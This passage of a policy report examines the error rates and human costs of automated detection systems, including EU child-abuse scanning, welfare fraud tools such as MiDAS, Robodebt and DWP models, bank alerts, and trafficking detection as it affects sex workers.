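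Poor records are not evidence that the benefit of scanning is small. NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement in 2025. More than 800 involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child, and more than 80,000 concerned sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual pictures. A prompt report in such a case could prevent serious harm, but NCMEC's totals do not show how often that happened, or how many of these reports began with software rather than with a person, such as a parent.

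### Images removed

Removals are easier to count. Meta acted on about 1.5 million items concerning EU users in 2024. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about images, videos and predatory text in 2025, and the images and videos were removed after 2.6 days on average. At the end of 2025, it was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which can use them to find further copies.

Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in material sent to NCMEC. Antje Monshausen of the child-protection group ECPAT Deutschland (2026) said that victims relive the violence each time someone views or shares images of it. Removing another copy of a familiar picture therefore matters a great deal to the person it shows, even though the copy may be no use to an investigator. Some of the reports that police regard as junk may come from flags that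 a survivor would have wanted.

Removal counts measure how much material companies found, but don't measure how much is left. In 2025, 52% of the images and 72% of the videos that companies reported to NCMEC were repeats, probably both because hash matching is good at catching known material and because offenders upload it again as fast as companies remove it.

### Two gaps in the EU's exemption

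Companies have twice lacked a specific legal exemption for scanning private messages in the EU, and these gaps allow a rough test of what scanning contributes. The first began in December 2020 and lasted until the exemption took effect the following year. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a fall of about 58% in reports concerning the EU during that gap. The second ran from 3 April to July 2026.

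Before the second gap, the BKA had warned of a drastic decline in reports. The BDK, a German detectives' union, expected police to lose a substantial part of their leads and detect fewer cases of abuse. As far as anyone could tell from the number of reports, neither had happened by late June. The number had slipped a little, but the BKA told Meister that the figures regularly fluctuate and that it could not yet find a concrete link to the end of the exemption. At more than 500 a day, reports were not far below the 2024 average of 562.

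In the first gap, Facebook, the largest source of reports, stopped scanning messages in the EU in December 2020. In the second, in 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The German figures support the claim that reports keep coming as long as companies keep scanning, which is narrower than Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary. If a court had ordered the companies to stop, the 2020 drop in reports would be a better guide to what followed.

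Even the first gap is hard to interpret. It covered the first seven months of 2021, yet the BKA received 41% more reports from NCMEC that year than in 2020. Reports about public posts may have grown, or companies may have caught up later in the year. Police also have other sources. According to a separate count in the Bundestag's *49.231 Hinweise auf kinderpornografische Inhalte in 2025* (2026), tips about online abuse material recorded by the BKA and German hotlines rose from 31,536 in 2024 to 49,231 in 2025.

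A bigger change came while the exemption was still in force, when reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from 831,700 in 2023 to 344,200 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide drop that year to end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages. The number of children identified in EU countries rose from 2,666 to 3,111 over the same period, excluding Germany, and Malta because it switched to a different source. If that number depended closely on the number of such reports, it should have fallen too. Without Finland, however, it did fall, and Finnish police have to label each online case by hand.

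## Audits and inquiries into fraud detection

Judges, auditors and journalists have obtained unusually detailed records of how benefits agencies' fraud detection systems work and fail. The error rates in those records need careful reading because an overpayment can come from fraud, a claimant's honest mistake or an agency error. A flag can therefore correctly identify an overpayment and still be a false positive for fraud.

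### Michigan's MiDAS

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system for detecting fraud. Law professor Michele Gilman writes in *Code and Consequences* (2026) that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

MiDAS seems to have used simple rules to look for discrepancies between records. One rule spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the quarter's weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If she had truthfully reported no income after the layoff, MiDAS treated her report as a discrepancy.

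MiDAS posted questionnaires to claimants' online accounts and gave them ten days to answer. Because the system searched up to six years back, many recipients no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If they failed to answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud.

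Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused over 40,000 people of fraud and demanded penalties of up to 400%. It seized tax refunds and garnished wages. Some people owed more than $187,000, and some struggled to find work because the fraud finding appeared in background checks. Gilman puts the number of bankruptcies at more than a thousand in one passage and over 11,000 in another. Some of these people might have gone bankrupt anyway, since all of them had recently been unemployed, and neither figure accounts for this.

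Michigan reviewed over 22,000 fraud findings from its MiDAS unemployment system and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. The state had not yet reviewed the rest of the 40,000 accusations, though people often apply the 93% figure to all of them. Robert Charette later reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that 85% of the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part.

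Michigan's main remedy, a 2017 law that requires human involvement in fraud findings, may still allow many false accusations. When employees were involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, and nearly 10,000 people were wrongly accused. Employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so comparing this error rate with the rate for fully automated findings doesn't show how many errors they prevented.

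Michigan had plenty of warning before it stopped the automatic findings in 2015. Administrative judges were criticising the agency's evidence by 2014, and its managers responded by complaining about the judges. Penalty income had also risen from $3 million a year to $69 million. The state refunded $20.8 million in 2017, but a class action by wrongly accused claimants was not settled until 2024, for $20 million.

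### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale. It compared people's benefit payments with their tax returns, which showed only annual income. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would seem to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

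Robodebt had no classifier, and it could be wrong even when the tax records were accurate, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. Raising a threshold or training on better data would therefore not have fixed it. The government nonetheless treated discrepancies as debts and left people to disprove them, often by finding old payslips. Under the earlier process, officials reviewed discrepancies before the government demanded money.

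According to Gilman, over 526,000 people received these notices. She calls them accusations of fraud, although they demanded repayment of alleged overpayments, which can result from honest mistakes. Some people took out loans or emptied their retirement savings to pay. Inquiries have linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

The government ended Robodebt in November 2019 after claimants challenged it in court, where the debts proved unlawful. It later promised refunds to more than 380,000 people as part of a settlement worth about 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that welfare fraud, which ministers had used to justify it, occurred in less than 0.1% of cases.

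### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a predictive model to score the fraud risk of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Dual nationality was one of the factors in the score. People of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely as others to come under suspicion.

The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents and ordered them to repay benefits, often thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why the authority suspected them or which documents were missing. Gilman reports that officials had no evidence of wrongful intent in 94% of cases. This figure is close to Michigan's 93%, but some of the Dutch parents had made administrative mistakes, so the model could have correctly flagged problems with their claims. The authority's response was out of proportion to those mistakes.

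More than 1,600 children of affected families went into foster care. That number doesn't show how many were placed there because of the authority's actions, though sudden debt strains a family. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised victims up to 30,000 euros each, but payments have been slow and many victims' debts have continued to grow.

A separate Dutch system, SyRI, combined records from several government agencies to find people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in areas with many poor and migrant residents. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked. The ruling is evidence of inadequate safeguards rather than low precision, because it did not depend on how often SyRI was wrong.

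### Child Benefit and airline records

A recent British case shows how quickly a reasonable pilot scheme can go wrong. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, the Home Office compared airline records with HMRC's list of claimants and flagged people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

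The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) compares the 2024 pilot with the first full rollout. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. Of the people HMRC then investigated, 61% were ineligible for the benefit.

HMRC used temporary staff for the rollout in August 2025. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office also searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and by October it had done so to 23,794 claimants. Airline records show who planned to fly, so some of these claimants may have cancelled their trips. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland by road.

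| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed as eligible, or removed by the payroll check | 46% | 59% |

The percentages for the pilot include the matches that staff removed before opening an enquiry, so moving the payroll check should have had little effect on the fall from 54% to 38%. The longer search period may explain some of the fall, because more people would have gone abroad and since returned. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once complaints began, to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. If HMRC is right, some ineligible claimants may have kept their benefit.

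The payroll check mattered a great deal to people employed in Britain, who would otherwise have kept their money while HMRC investigated. Most of the claimants probably received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls.

The number of eligible people who lost payments is unclear. The 59% would be about 14,000 claimants, but the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives both the 59% figure and a total of "over 8000". The lower number may leave out people whom the payroll check cleared.

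By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It cited the low number of complaints and compensation payments as a sign that claimants' experience had not been too bad. Like counts of appeals to platforms, these figures cover only the people who complained. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long it had taken on average to restore claimants' payments.

The rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of what HMRC had expected for the year. When the rollout restarted in March 2026, HMRC gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments. Child Benefit averages about £160 a month per family, so the same delay in 2025 would have meant paying roughly £1.5 million to about 9,000 ineligible claimants. That is a small part of the £60 million, and the delay would have spared many eligible families a sudden loss of income. HMRC also restored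 the early payroll check and began with 50 new cases a week. It later wrote to MPs that the checks had become routine.

### Britain's Housing Benefit reviews

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk model to choose Housing Benefit claims for local councils to review. According to DWP's *A9/2020* (2020), a circular to councils, the model predicts whether a claimant's circumstances have changed. It does not predict fraud. In a 2019 pilot with 16 councils, reviews led to a change in benefit for 64% of high-risk claims and 22% of medium-risk claims.

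The model did much worse in regular use. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, uses figures obtained from DWP and reports that only one in three people reviewed over three years was receiving the wrong amount. If the 200,000 people wrongly flagged were the other two-thirds, councils reviewed about 300,000 claims. The group estimates that the unnecessary reviews cost £4.4 million, which is consistent with the £21.43 that DWP paid councils for each review.

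The best test of the model would be a comparison with a random sample of claims, but neither source gives results for one. The nearest substitute is the pilot's 22% for medium-risk claims. By that comparison, the model in regular use was still better than picking claims without it, but its advantage had shrunk from about three times to one and a half times. This comparison may be wrong if errors among medium-risk claims became more or less common after 2019.

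A simpler rule had done better in 2019, when DWP also had councils review 72,000 self-employed people whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year. 75% of those reviews changed the benefit. Self-employed people's incomes vary more than most, so the rule wouldn't work for everybody. But DWP could find these claims without machine learning, and the reason for each review was easy to explain.

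The consequences of a flag were also much milder than in Michigan. A council asked for current evidence and recalculated the benefit, which could go up or down. In the pilot, this took staff an average of 24 minutes. Producing bank statements is still unpleasant, especially for someone who fears losing her home, but the council had not accused her of anything. A precision of one in three can be acceptable for such a review but would be indefensible for an automatic fraud finding. DWP's *A2/2026* (2026) continues the reviews for claimants of pension age until March 2027.

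### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine learning classifier to score these requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The employee does not see the score, and the department mixes in some low-risk requests so that staff cannot assume every case is suspicious.

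DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests as random selection. It doesn't give the model's precision, so readers can't tell how many of the people it refers are legitimate claimants. DWP estimates that fraud and error took at most £60 million of the £800 million it advanced in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If random requests were fraudulent that often, the model's precision would be about 22%, and nearly four in five people it referred would be legitimate claimants. This is a rough guide because DWP's estimate covers money it paid out, not requests it refused.

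For legitimate claimants whose requests staff approve, the model adds a median delay of one day. That matters to someone without money for food, but it is a small harm compared with most others in these cases. Wrongful refusals are more serious, and DWP's figures don't show them because DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an employee refuses the advance. Wrongful refusals therefore raise the model's apparent precision.

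DWP also compared groups of claimants. In the table, a figure of 2 would mean twice the rate of the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Rate of referral | Share of referrals refused | DWP's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
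| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

DWP calls a result consistent when both figures are above one or both are below it. This is a weak test of fairness. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 UK nationals and staff refuse 20 of them. It would then refer 227 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals, and staff would refuse about 44. The precision is almost the same for both groups, but about 183 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals have their requests needlessly delayed, compared with 80 of every 1,000 UK nationals.

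Assuming the same starting figures for single claimants, the model would refer 83 of every 1,000 couples, and staff would refuse only 4 of those 83. Couples would be about as likely as single people to face a needless check, but referrals of couples would be much less likely to be correct. DWP regards this as a good outcome.

Such conflicts are hard to avoid when one group commits less fraud than another, since precision depends on the base rate. An agency therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. For a system that delays payments, equal false positive rates seem the better choice, because the false positive rate measures how often honest claimants are flagged.

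DWP could not test for discrimination by race, sex or disability because too few of the people it referred had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis did find disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality.

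In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepts DWP's assurance that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check this. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain why the model refers foreign nationals more than twice as often. Other details of a claim can vary with nationality and could produce the gap.

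In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's top official, Schofield (2025), puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests for advances. Auditors had estimated in 2020 that fraudsters made around 100,000 false requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. Advances fraud has fallen a great deal since then, but DWP introduced several other controls over the same period. The model may also deter some fraudsters, whom a count of refusals would not include.

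Schofield also writes that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of requests are fraudulent. Yet DWP must have results from a random sample, or it could not have calculated that the model was 2.9 times better. If DWP published the share of that sample that staff refused, outsiders could estimate the model's precision without learning anything about how it works.

In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how outcomes differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is now testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.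 Staff will again make the decisions.

### Tests of fairness in Sweden, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Sweden provides better evidence about unequal errors because its social insurance agency investigated some people at random. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data on more than 6,000 people the agency investigated in 2017 over claims for the care of sick children. About 1,000 of them were chosen at random, which let the journalists estimate how common mistakes in claims were in each group. They reported in *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* (2024) that the agency's model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees more often than others.

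Journalists at WIRED and Lighthouse Reports obtained the model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. The city had trained it on past investigations. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a recipient's score. The journalists' experiment compared scores for people who differed in one respect, so it does not show how often the model was wrong about each group.

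Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications using 15 characteristics that did not include nationality or gender. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that an early version still wrongly flagged applicants with foreign nationalities more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then gave some training examples more weight than others, which largely removed the difference in tests on past cases.

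The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at choosing those who needed investigation. The city abandoned the model.

The pilot was so small that the differences between groups could partly be chance. But Smart Check also failed to meet Amsterdam's goal of investigating fewer people without missing more problems. Removing a bias from the historical data did not make the model fair to new applicants, and the city discovered this only because it kept measuring errors during the pilot.

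### Alerts at banks

Writers on financial crime often claim that more than 90% of banks' alerts are false. Consultants and software companies repeat the figure, usually without a count to support it. One of the few published counts comes from *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. The 19 banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million money-laundering alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts.

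The survey supports the claim only if a false alert means one that did not lead to a report. Several alerts can contribute to one report, so the share of useful alerts may be higher than 4%. Banks rarely learn whether the customers they reported were innocent, or whether customers whose alerts they dismissed were laundering money. The median bank in the survey heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. The banks also had an interest in showing that the rules wasted their time.

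These figures describe money-laundering alerts at large American banks. They can't be applied to a bank that blocks suspicious card payments, and they don't measure harm to customers. Most people never learn that an analyst looked at their transactions and took no further action. The damage is far greater when a bank closes an account without explanation, as some have done to sex workers.

### The cost of undetected fraud

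These systems are meant to prevent real losses. Criminals stole an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Fraud and error in benefit expenditure* (2026). About £9.9 billion of that was overpaid, according to the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

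Fraud also harms honest claimants. Criminals have used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits, and the victims may have trouble making their own claims. Fraud can also give politicians a reason to cut or obstruct benefits. After a large fraud scheme in Minnesota, the Trump administration froze childcare and welfare funds in other states unconnected to the scheme. Better detection could protect people from these harms if it finds the criminals.

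Gilman argues that governments have too often pursued the wrong people. In her account, organised groups commit most of the serious fraud by exploiting stolen data and weak online systems, while agencies use automation against poor people who make mistakes with complicated rules. Her cases support the claim about agencies well. But she chose well-known failures, and a system that successfully prevents identity theft is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry, so her cases cannot show how often fraud detection goes wrong.

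Britain's Targeted Case Reviews used about 6,000 people to check Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that DWP had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £500 per review. That is more than a hundred times the direct savings from the advances model. The savings don't show how many claimants had done nothing wrong, or how much of their time the reviews took and how much worry they caused.

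Gilman proposes a "support-first" approach, in which agencies simplify their rules, test software before using it and publish data about its errors. She also wants people to oversee automated decisions. The Michigan and HMRC cases suggest that oversight needs to come before an agency takes anyone's money, and that the people doing it need enough time and training to disagree with the software.

The same records can also help claimants. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* estimates that the department underpaid people by £1.2 billion that year. One of its rules for selecting Housing Benefit claims for councils compares declared earnings with tax records to find self-employed people who may be receiving too little.

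## Interviews and surveys of sex workers

Sex workers who are not trafficked are more exposed to trafficking detection than anyone else. They use the same advertising websites, phone apps and payment services as trafficking victims, and even the best indicators only weakly distinguish the two groups. Where sex work is illegal or stigmatised, it is also harder for them to contest a flag, because they may have to reveal their occupation to the police, a landlord or a court.

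Most of the evidence about sex workers wrongly picked out by trafficking searches comes from what the workers themselves have told researchers. Nobody keeps files on these cases comparable to those that let auditors count benefits agencies' mistakes.

### Who answered the researchers

*Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach* (Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews about a North American platform that texts people who advertise sex. The interviewees were 6 of the platform's developers, 17 staff and volunteers from 14 outreach organisations, and 24 people with experience of selling sex. For *Policing sex work online*, a Canadian master's thesis, Brown (2024) interviewed 18 sex workers, an employee of a sex workers' rights organisation and two academics about software that searches advertisements for trafficking. *Between Opportunities, Anti-Trafficking,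 and Techno-Solutionist Pushes* (Buonaguidi, 2025) draws on ten interviews in Italy, mostly with anti-trafficking workers, and six weeks of observing four advertising websites.

The best-known survey is Hacking//Hustling's *Erased* (2020), which sex workers designed and ran. Blunt and Wolf collected 98 responses online, then used an adapted version to survey 38 workers, most of them street-based, through a mutual-aid group in Massachusetts.

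The North American researchers recruited sex workers largely through support organisations, rights groups and social media. A woman whose trafficker watches her phone is unlikely to answer such an invitation. Bhalerao and Brown also interviewed only adults, and only in English. People with a grievance about police or platforms have more reason to take part, so the percentages from these samples don't apply to sex workers in general.

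The researchers disclosed their own views. Brown told participants at the start that she regards sex work as work. Bhalerao's team set out to make the texts more effective, but by the time it analysed the interviews, every member opposed arresting adults for selling sex. New colleagues and wider reading prompted much of that shift, so the change isn't independent evidence against the platform.

### Unsolicited outreach

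The platform that Bhalerao and colleagues studied, which they did not name, copies phone numbers from sex advertisements along with the advertised age, gender and location. An organisation selects a group, sends everyone in it the same text and continues the conversation with those who reply. One developer described the aim as helping people leave the sex trade, whether or not anyone had forced them into it.

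About 5% of recipients replied, counting refusals. Before the platform existed, one organisation's volunteers spent two hours contacting 25 women by hand and got at most one reply, a response rate of no more than 4%. The software therefore seems to have barely changed the response rate while greatly increasing the number of strangers who received a text.

Nearly all the sex workers had needed help at some point, usually with money, legal problems, health care or taxes. Many of the organisations were religious, and some opened with a Bible verse. They told the developers that recipients often asked for prayer, but the developers checked the conversations and found that few if any had.

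Staff often took silence as a reason to keep texting. One expected replies only after three to five months of texts, and another said that a request not to call again might or might not be respected. Each message is risky because a partner or relative may see it. One woman recalled colleagues in massage parlours saying that their boyfriends would kill them if they knew. The text may also reach a stranger, since some sex workers rent numbers from a texting service that later passes them to other customers. When a number had a new user, staff tended to guess that a trafficker had taken the phone.

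A few sex workers welcomed the idea of being contacted, and some asked the interviewers where to find help. Bhalerao and colleagues still concluded that the texts were ineffective and at worst harmful, and that the benefits did not justify sending them to adults. The interviews are good evidence of fear and lost privacy, but they can't establish how many people the texts have exposed or how many victims they have helped. Every organisation reported more success when people came to it through a hotline or referral. That is significant because the organisations use the platform themselves, although people who call a hotline already want help.

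The researchers suggested ending every text with an offer to stop, keeping a shared list of people not to contact, and respecting the working hours in advertisements. They took their findings to three organisations, and none was willing to change its practice. Organisations explained that the anti-sex-industry messages on their websites brought in donations.

One of Brown's participants had worked on a similar pilot project, which used AI to contact sex workers. She said the project found one trafficking case and upset most of the people it reached.

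Italian organisations phone or message advertisers to offer help with documents, health care and finding other work. Buonaguidi reports that most calls go unanswered. In Milan, where hundreds of new advertisements appear each day, staff look first for women who offer unprotected sex or say they are available around the clock. In the American cases that Lugo-Graulich analysed, advertisements offering round-the-clock availability were, if anything, less likely to involve trafficking. Italy may differ, and the Milan staff are looking for vulnerability in general, but they could be calling the wrong people first, though a wrong choice leads to an unwanted phone call rather than a raid.

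The organisations did not have time to call everyone, and they almost always left out men. Searching advertisements may also miss many victims. Nigerians made up 57% of the migrants identified as potential trafficking victims in Italy in 2021, yet they were not among the 20 most common nationalities on advertising sites, according to figures from a site where clients review sex workers. Outreach workers think that Nigerian women find clients on Facebook. The Nigerian share of identified victims may also be high partly because of years of outreach on the streets, where Nigerian women were easier to meet.

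### Innocent reasons for suspicious advertisements

Brown described several supposed signs of trafficking to her 21 participants and asked what they made of them.

| Sign | Ordinary | Suspicious | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an advertisement and reposting it | 12 | 5 | Returning to the top of the page without paying a fee |
| Several names in one advertisement | 11 | 7 | Colleagues working together for safety |
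| One person posting many advertisements | 11 | 5 | A massage parlour reaching more clients |
| Changing the phone number | 10 | 6 | Avoiding a stalker, or losing a phone |

Thirteen participants also thought that neither suspicious words nor repeated wording would reveal exploitation. One woman in her fifties still advertised herself as "young". Another had copied her former agency's advertisement when she began working independently.

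An indicator that has an innocent explanation can still be useful if it is more common among victims. But the participants' disagreements should concern anyone who labels advertisements. One man said he would flag anyone who posted 200 advertisements a day, while another participant knew a massage parlour owner who posted that many to stay on the front page. Some customs, such as whether advertisements normally gave prices, varied by city. A former agency worker raised the more basic objection that advertisements are written for clients, whereas exploitation depends on how a manager treats the worker.

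### Police contact and deportation

Canadian immigration law bars migrants from working in the sex industry. If software wrongly flags a migrant's advertisement as trafficking and police pass her details to the border agency, she could face deportation even though the police set out to rescue her.

Detection tools may also be more likely to flag migrants. The support worker Brown interviewed said that women with little English rely on other people to write their advertisements, so the advertisements sound alike. Buonaguidi heard much the same in Italy, where intermediaries sell newcomers a package of text, photographs and regular reposting for up to €300 a week. Tools such as InfoShield would flag the repeated wording as suspicious.

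Seventeen of Brown's participants expected police use of such software to harm the industry, three said it depended on the officer, and one fully supported it. Their answers were mostly predictions. Brown presumed that police had not yet started using the models, although her list includes a Thorn tool that she says police already use.

They based their predictions on their experience of ordinary policing. One participant recalled that before a major sporting event, police raided only the massage parlours that advertised racialised workers. In her experience, officers came in with guns drawn, made the women lie on the floor and often gave them no chance to dress. Hacking//Hustling reported that women of colour accounted for 89% of arrests for loitering for prostitution in Brooklyn, and that many of them were transgender women whose cases went to special trafficking courts. Police selected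 these women without an algorithm, but software that sends police more leads would bring more people into contact with the same system.

Bhalerao and colleagues warn that a subpoena could force the owner of the outreach platform to give police the phone numbers in its database, including those of people who never answered a text.

### Lost advertising and screening tools

US authorities closed Backpage in April 2018, and FOSTA-SESTA took effect a few days later. The law, whose stated purpose was to reduce trafficking, weakened websites' protection from liability for what their users post. A site that can't tell which advertisements involve trafficking can protect itself by removing them all. The Lily's *One year ago a bill targeting online sex trafficking took effect* reports that Craigslist had already removed its personal advertisements to avoid legal trouble, and that dozens of smaller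 sites followed.

Of the 98 people who answered the online survey, 72.5% reported greater economic instability after April 2018, and 81% had difficulty advertising. Almost half said they could not afford an advertisement. Backpage had been free, and 40% of these respondents had found more than half their clients there.

Sex workers also lost ways of checking clients. Many had used "bad-date lists", where they warn each other about clients who are violent or don't pay, or had asked new clients for references from other sex workers. VerifyHim, a site used for these checks, was one of those that disappeared.

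Blunt and Wolf conclude that the changes increased sex workers' exposure to violence, but their figures do not show whether this happened. In the full report of *Erased*, 36% of the online group had experienced violence at some time before April 2018, and 34% had experienced it since. The second period lasted only about two years, so violence may have become much more frequent. But people may remember recent incidents better, and the survey did not record how often each person was attacked. The report nevertheless describes the 34% as people reporting an increase.

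The survey had no comparison group. Blunt and Wolf acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the law, the closure of Backpage and the platforms' existing policies, so they asked about life before and after April 2018. They also write that there is no evidence the law reduced trafficking, but a survey like theirs could hardly have detected a reduction.

New Zealand decriminalised sex work in 2003. Tichenor reports in *‘I’ve Never Been So Exploited’* that many sex workers there returned to the streets or brothels after Backpage closed, and that one advertising site came to dominate the market. A harsher local law can't explain these changes, so losing the website probably had an effect of its own.

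Sex workers have less bargaining power when few sites remain. An Italian activist told Buonaguidi that a first advertisement on one leading site cost €518. Most sites also demand a copy of an identity document. When US police raided the advertising site Eros in 2017, they seized copies belonging to sex workers from around the world.

Some sites ban entire nationalities, such as Romanians, on the assumption that they are likely to be trafficking victims. These bans use nationality as the only indicator of trafficking, so every independent Romanian sex worker is a false positive. A banned woman may have to pay an intermediary to advertise for her, which makes her more dependent on someone else and adds another supposed sign of trafficking to her advertisements.

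### Closed bank and payment accounts

A third of the online respondents said a payment company had removed them. One lost access to $500 at PayPal after a client put her work email address in the payment note. That happened around 2015, about three years before FOSTA-SESTA, so the law can't have caused every closure. Other respondents blamed clients who disputed payments, or abusive partners who had reported them.

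None of this establishes that companies were using an algorithm to detect trafficking. A company could have closed the same accounts because it prohibits payments for sex or wants to avoid disputed charges. Customers rarely learn which reason applied, and researchers who rely on what customers tell them can't find out either.

In the street-based group, 78% had no access to a bank account. Some may have lost accounts, but poverty, homelessness or missing documents could equally have prevented people from opening one.

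Account closures might also lead to new flags, because someone who can't use a bank or PayPal has a reason to pay for advertisements with cryptocurrency, one of the trafficking indicators Brown examined.

### Removed social media accounts

Brown's participants said that Instagram and X (formerly Twitter) took down their posts or hid them from other users without telling them. They described constant anxiety about losing their accounts and therefore their contact with clients. One said the software on Instagram and Facebook flagged pictures of fat sex workers more readily than pictures of thin ones in the same clothes.

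Brown left these experiences out of her main analysis, and they may have little to do with trafficking detection. Instagram's rules on nudity apply to everyone, so a removal can be correct under those rules and still cost someone her income. To show that a trafficking classifier was responsible, a researcher would need the company's record of why it acted.

Social media also helps sex workers stay safe, since many learn from each other there. Seventy per cent of the online survey group noticed a change after April 2018 in how they reached other sex workers online. Half said they had nevertheless become more involved in the community, some because they felt a greater need for protection.

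### Distrust of real help

Seventeen of Brown's participants did not trust the police. One, a Black woman who had survived trafficking, had reported the man responsible. She said police questioned her without a support person and never told her about services for victims. When the man died before his trial, an officer congratulated her. She would not call the police again, even if she thought her life was in danger.

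Another participant, who supports sex workers during police operations, said that officers looking for trafficking had held a young woman in jail for hours without support. Software was not involved in her case, but a more accurate detector would still send victims to the same police.

Distrust extends to charities. Several people told Bhalerao and colleagues that they would suspect that an unexpected text came from the police, and some organisations need a real name before they can pay a bill. An offer of housing or counselling may fail because of how the organisation found the phone number. The interviews can't show how many victims have refused help for this reason, and those who stayed silent are the least likely to take part in a study.

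### Who reports the most harm

Twenty of Brown's participants expected trafficking-detection software to harm already marginalised people most, particularly migrant, racialised, transgender and poor sex workers. This expectation is best supported for migrants, because the studies explain both why software might flag their advertisements and why contact with the police could seriously harm them.

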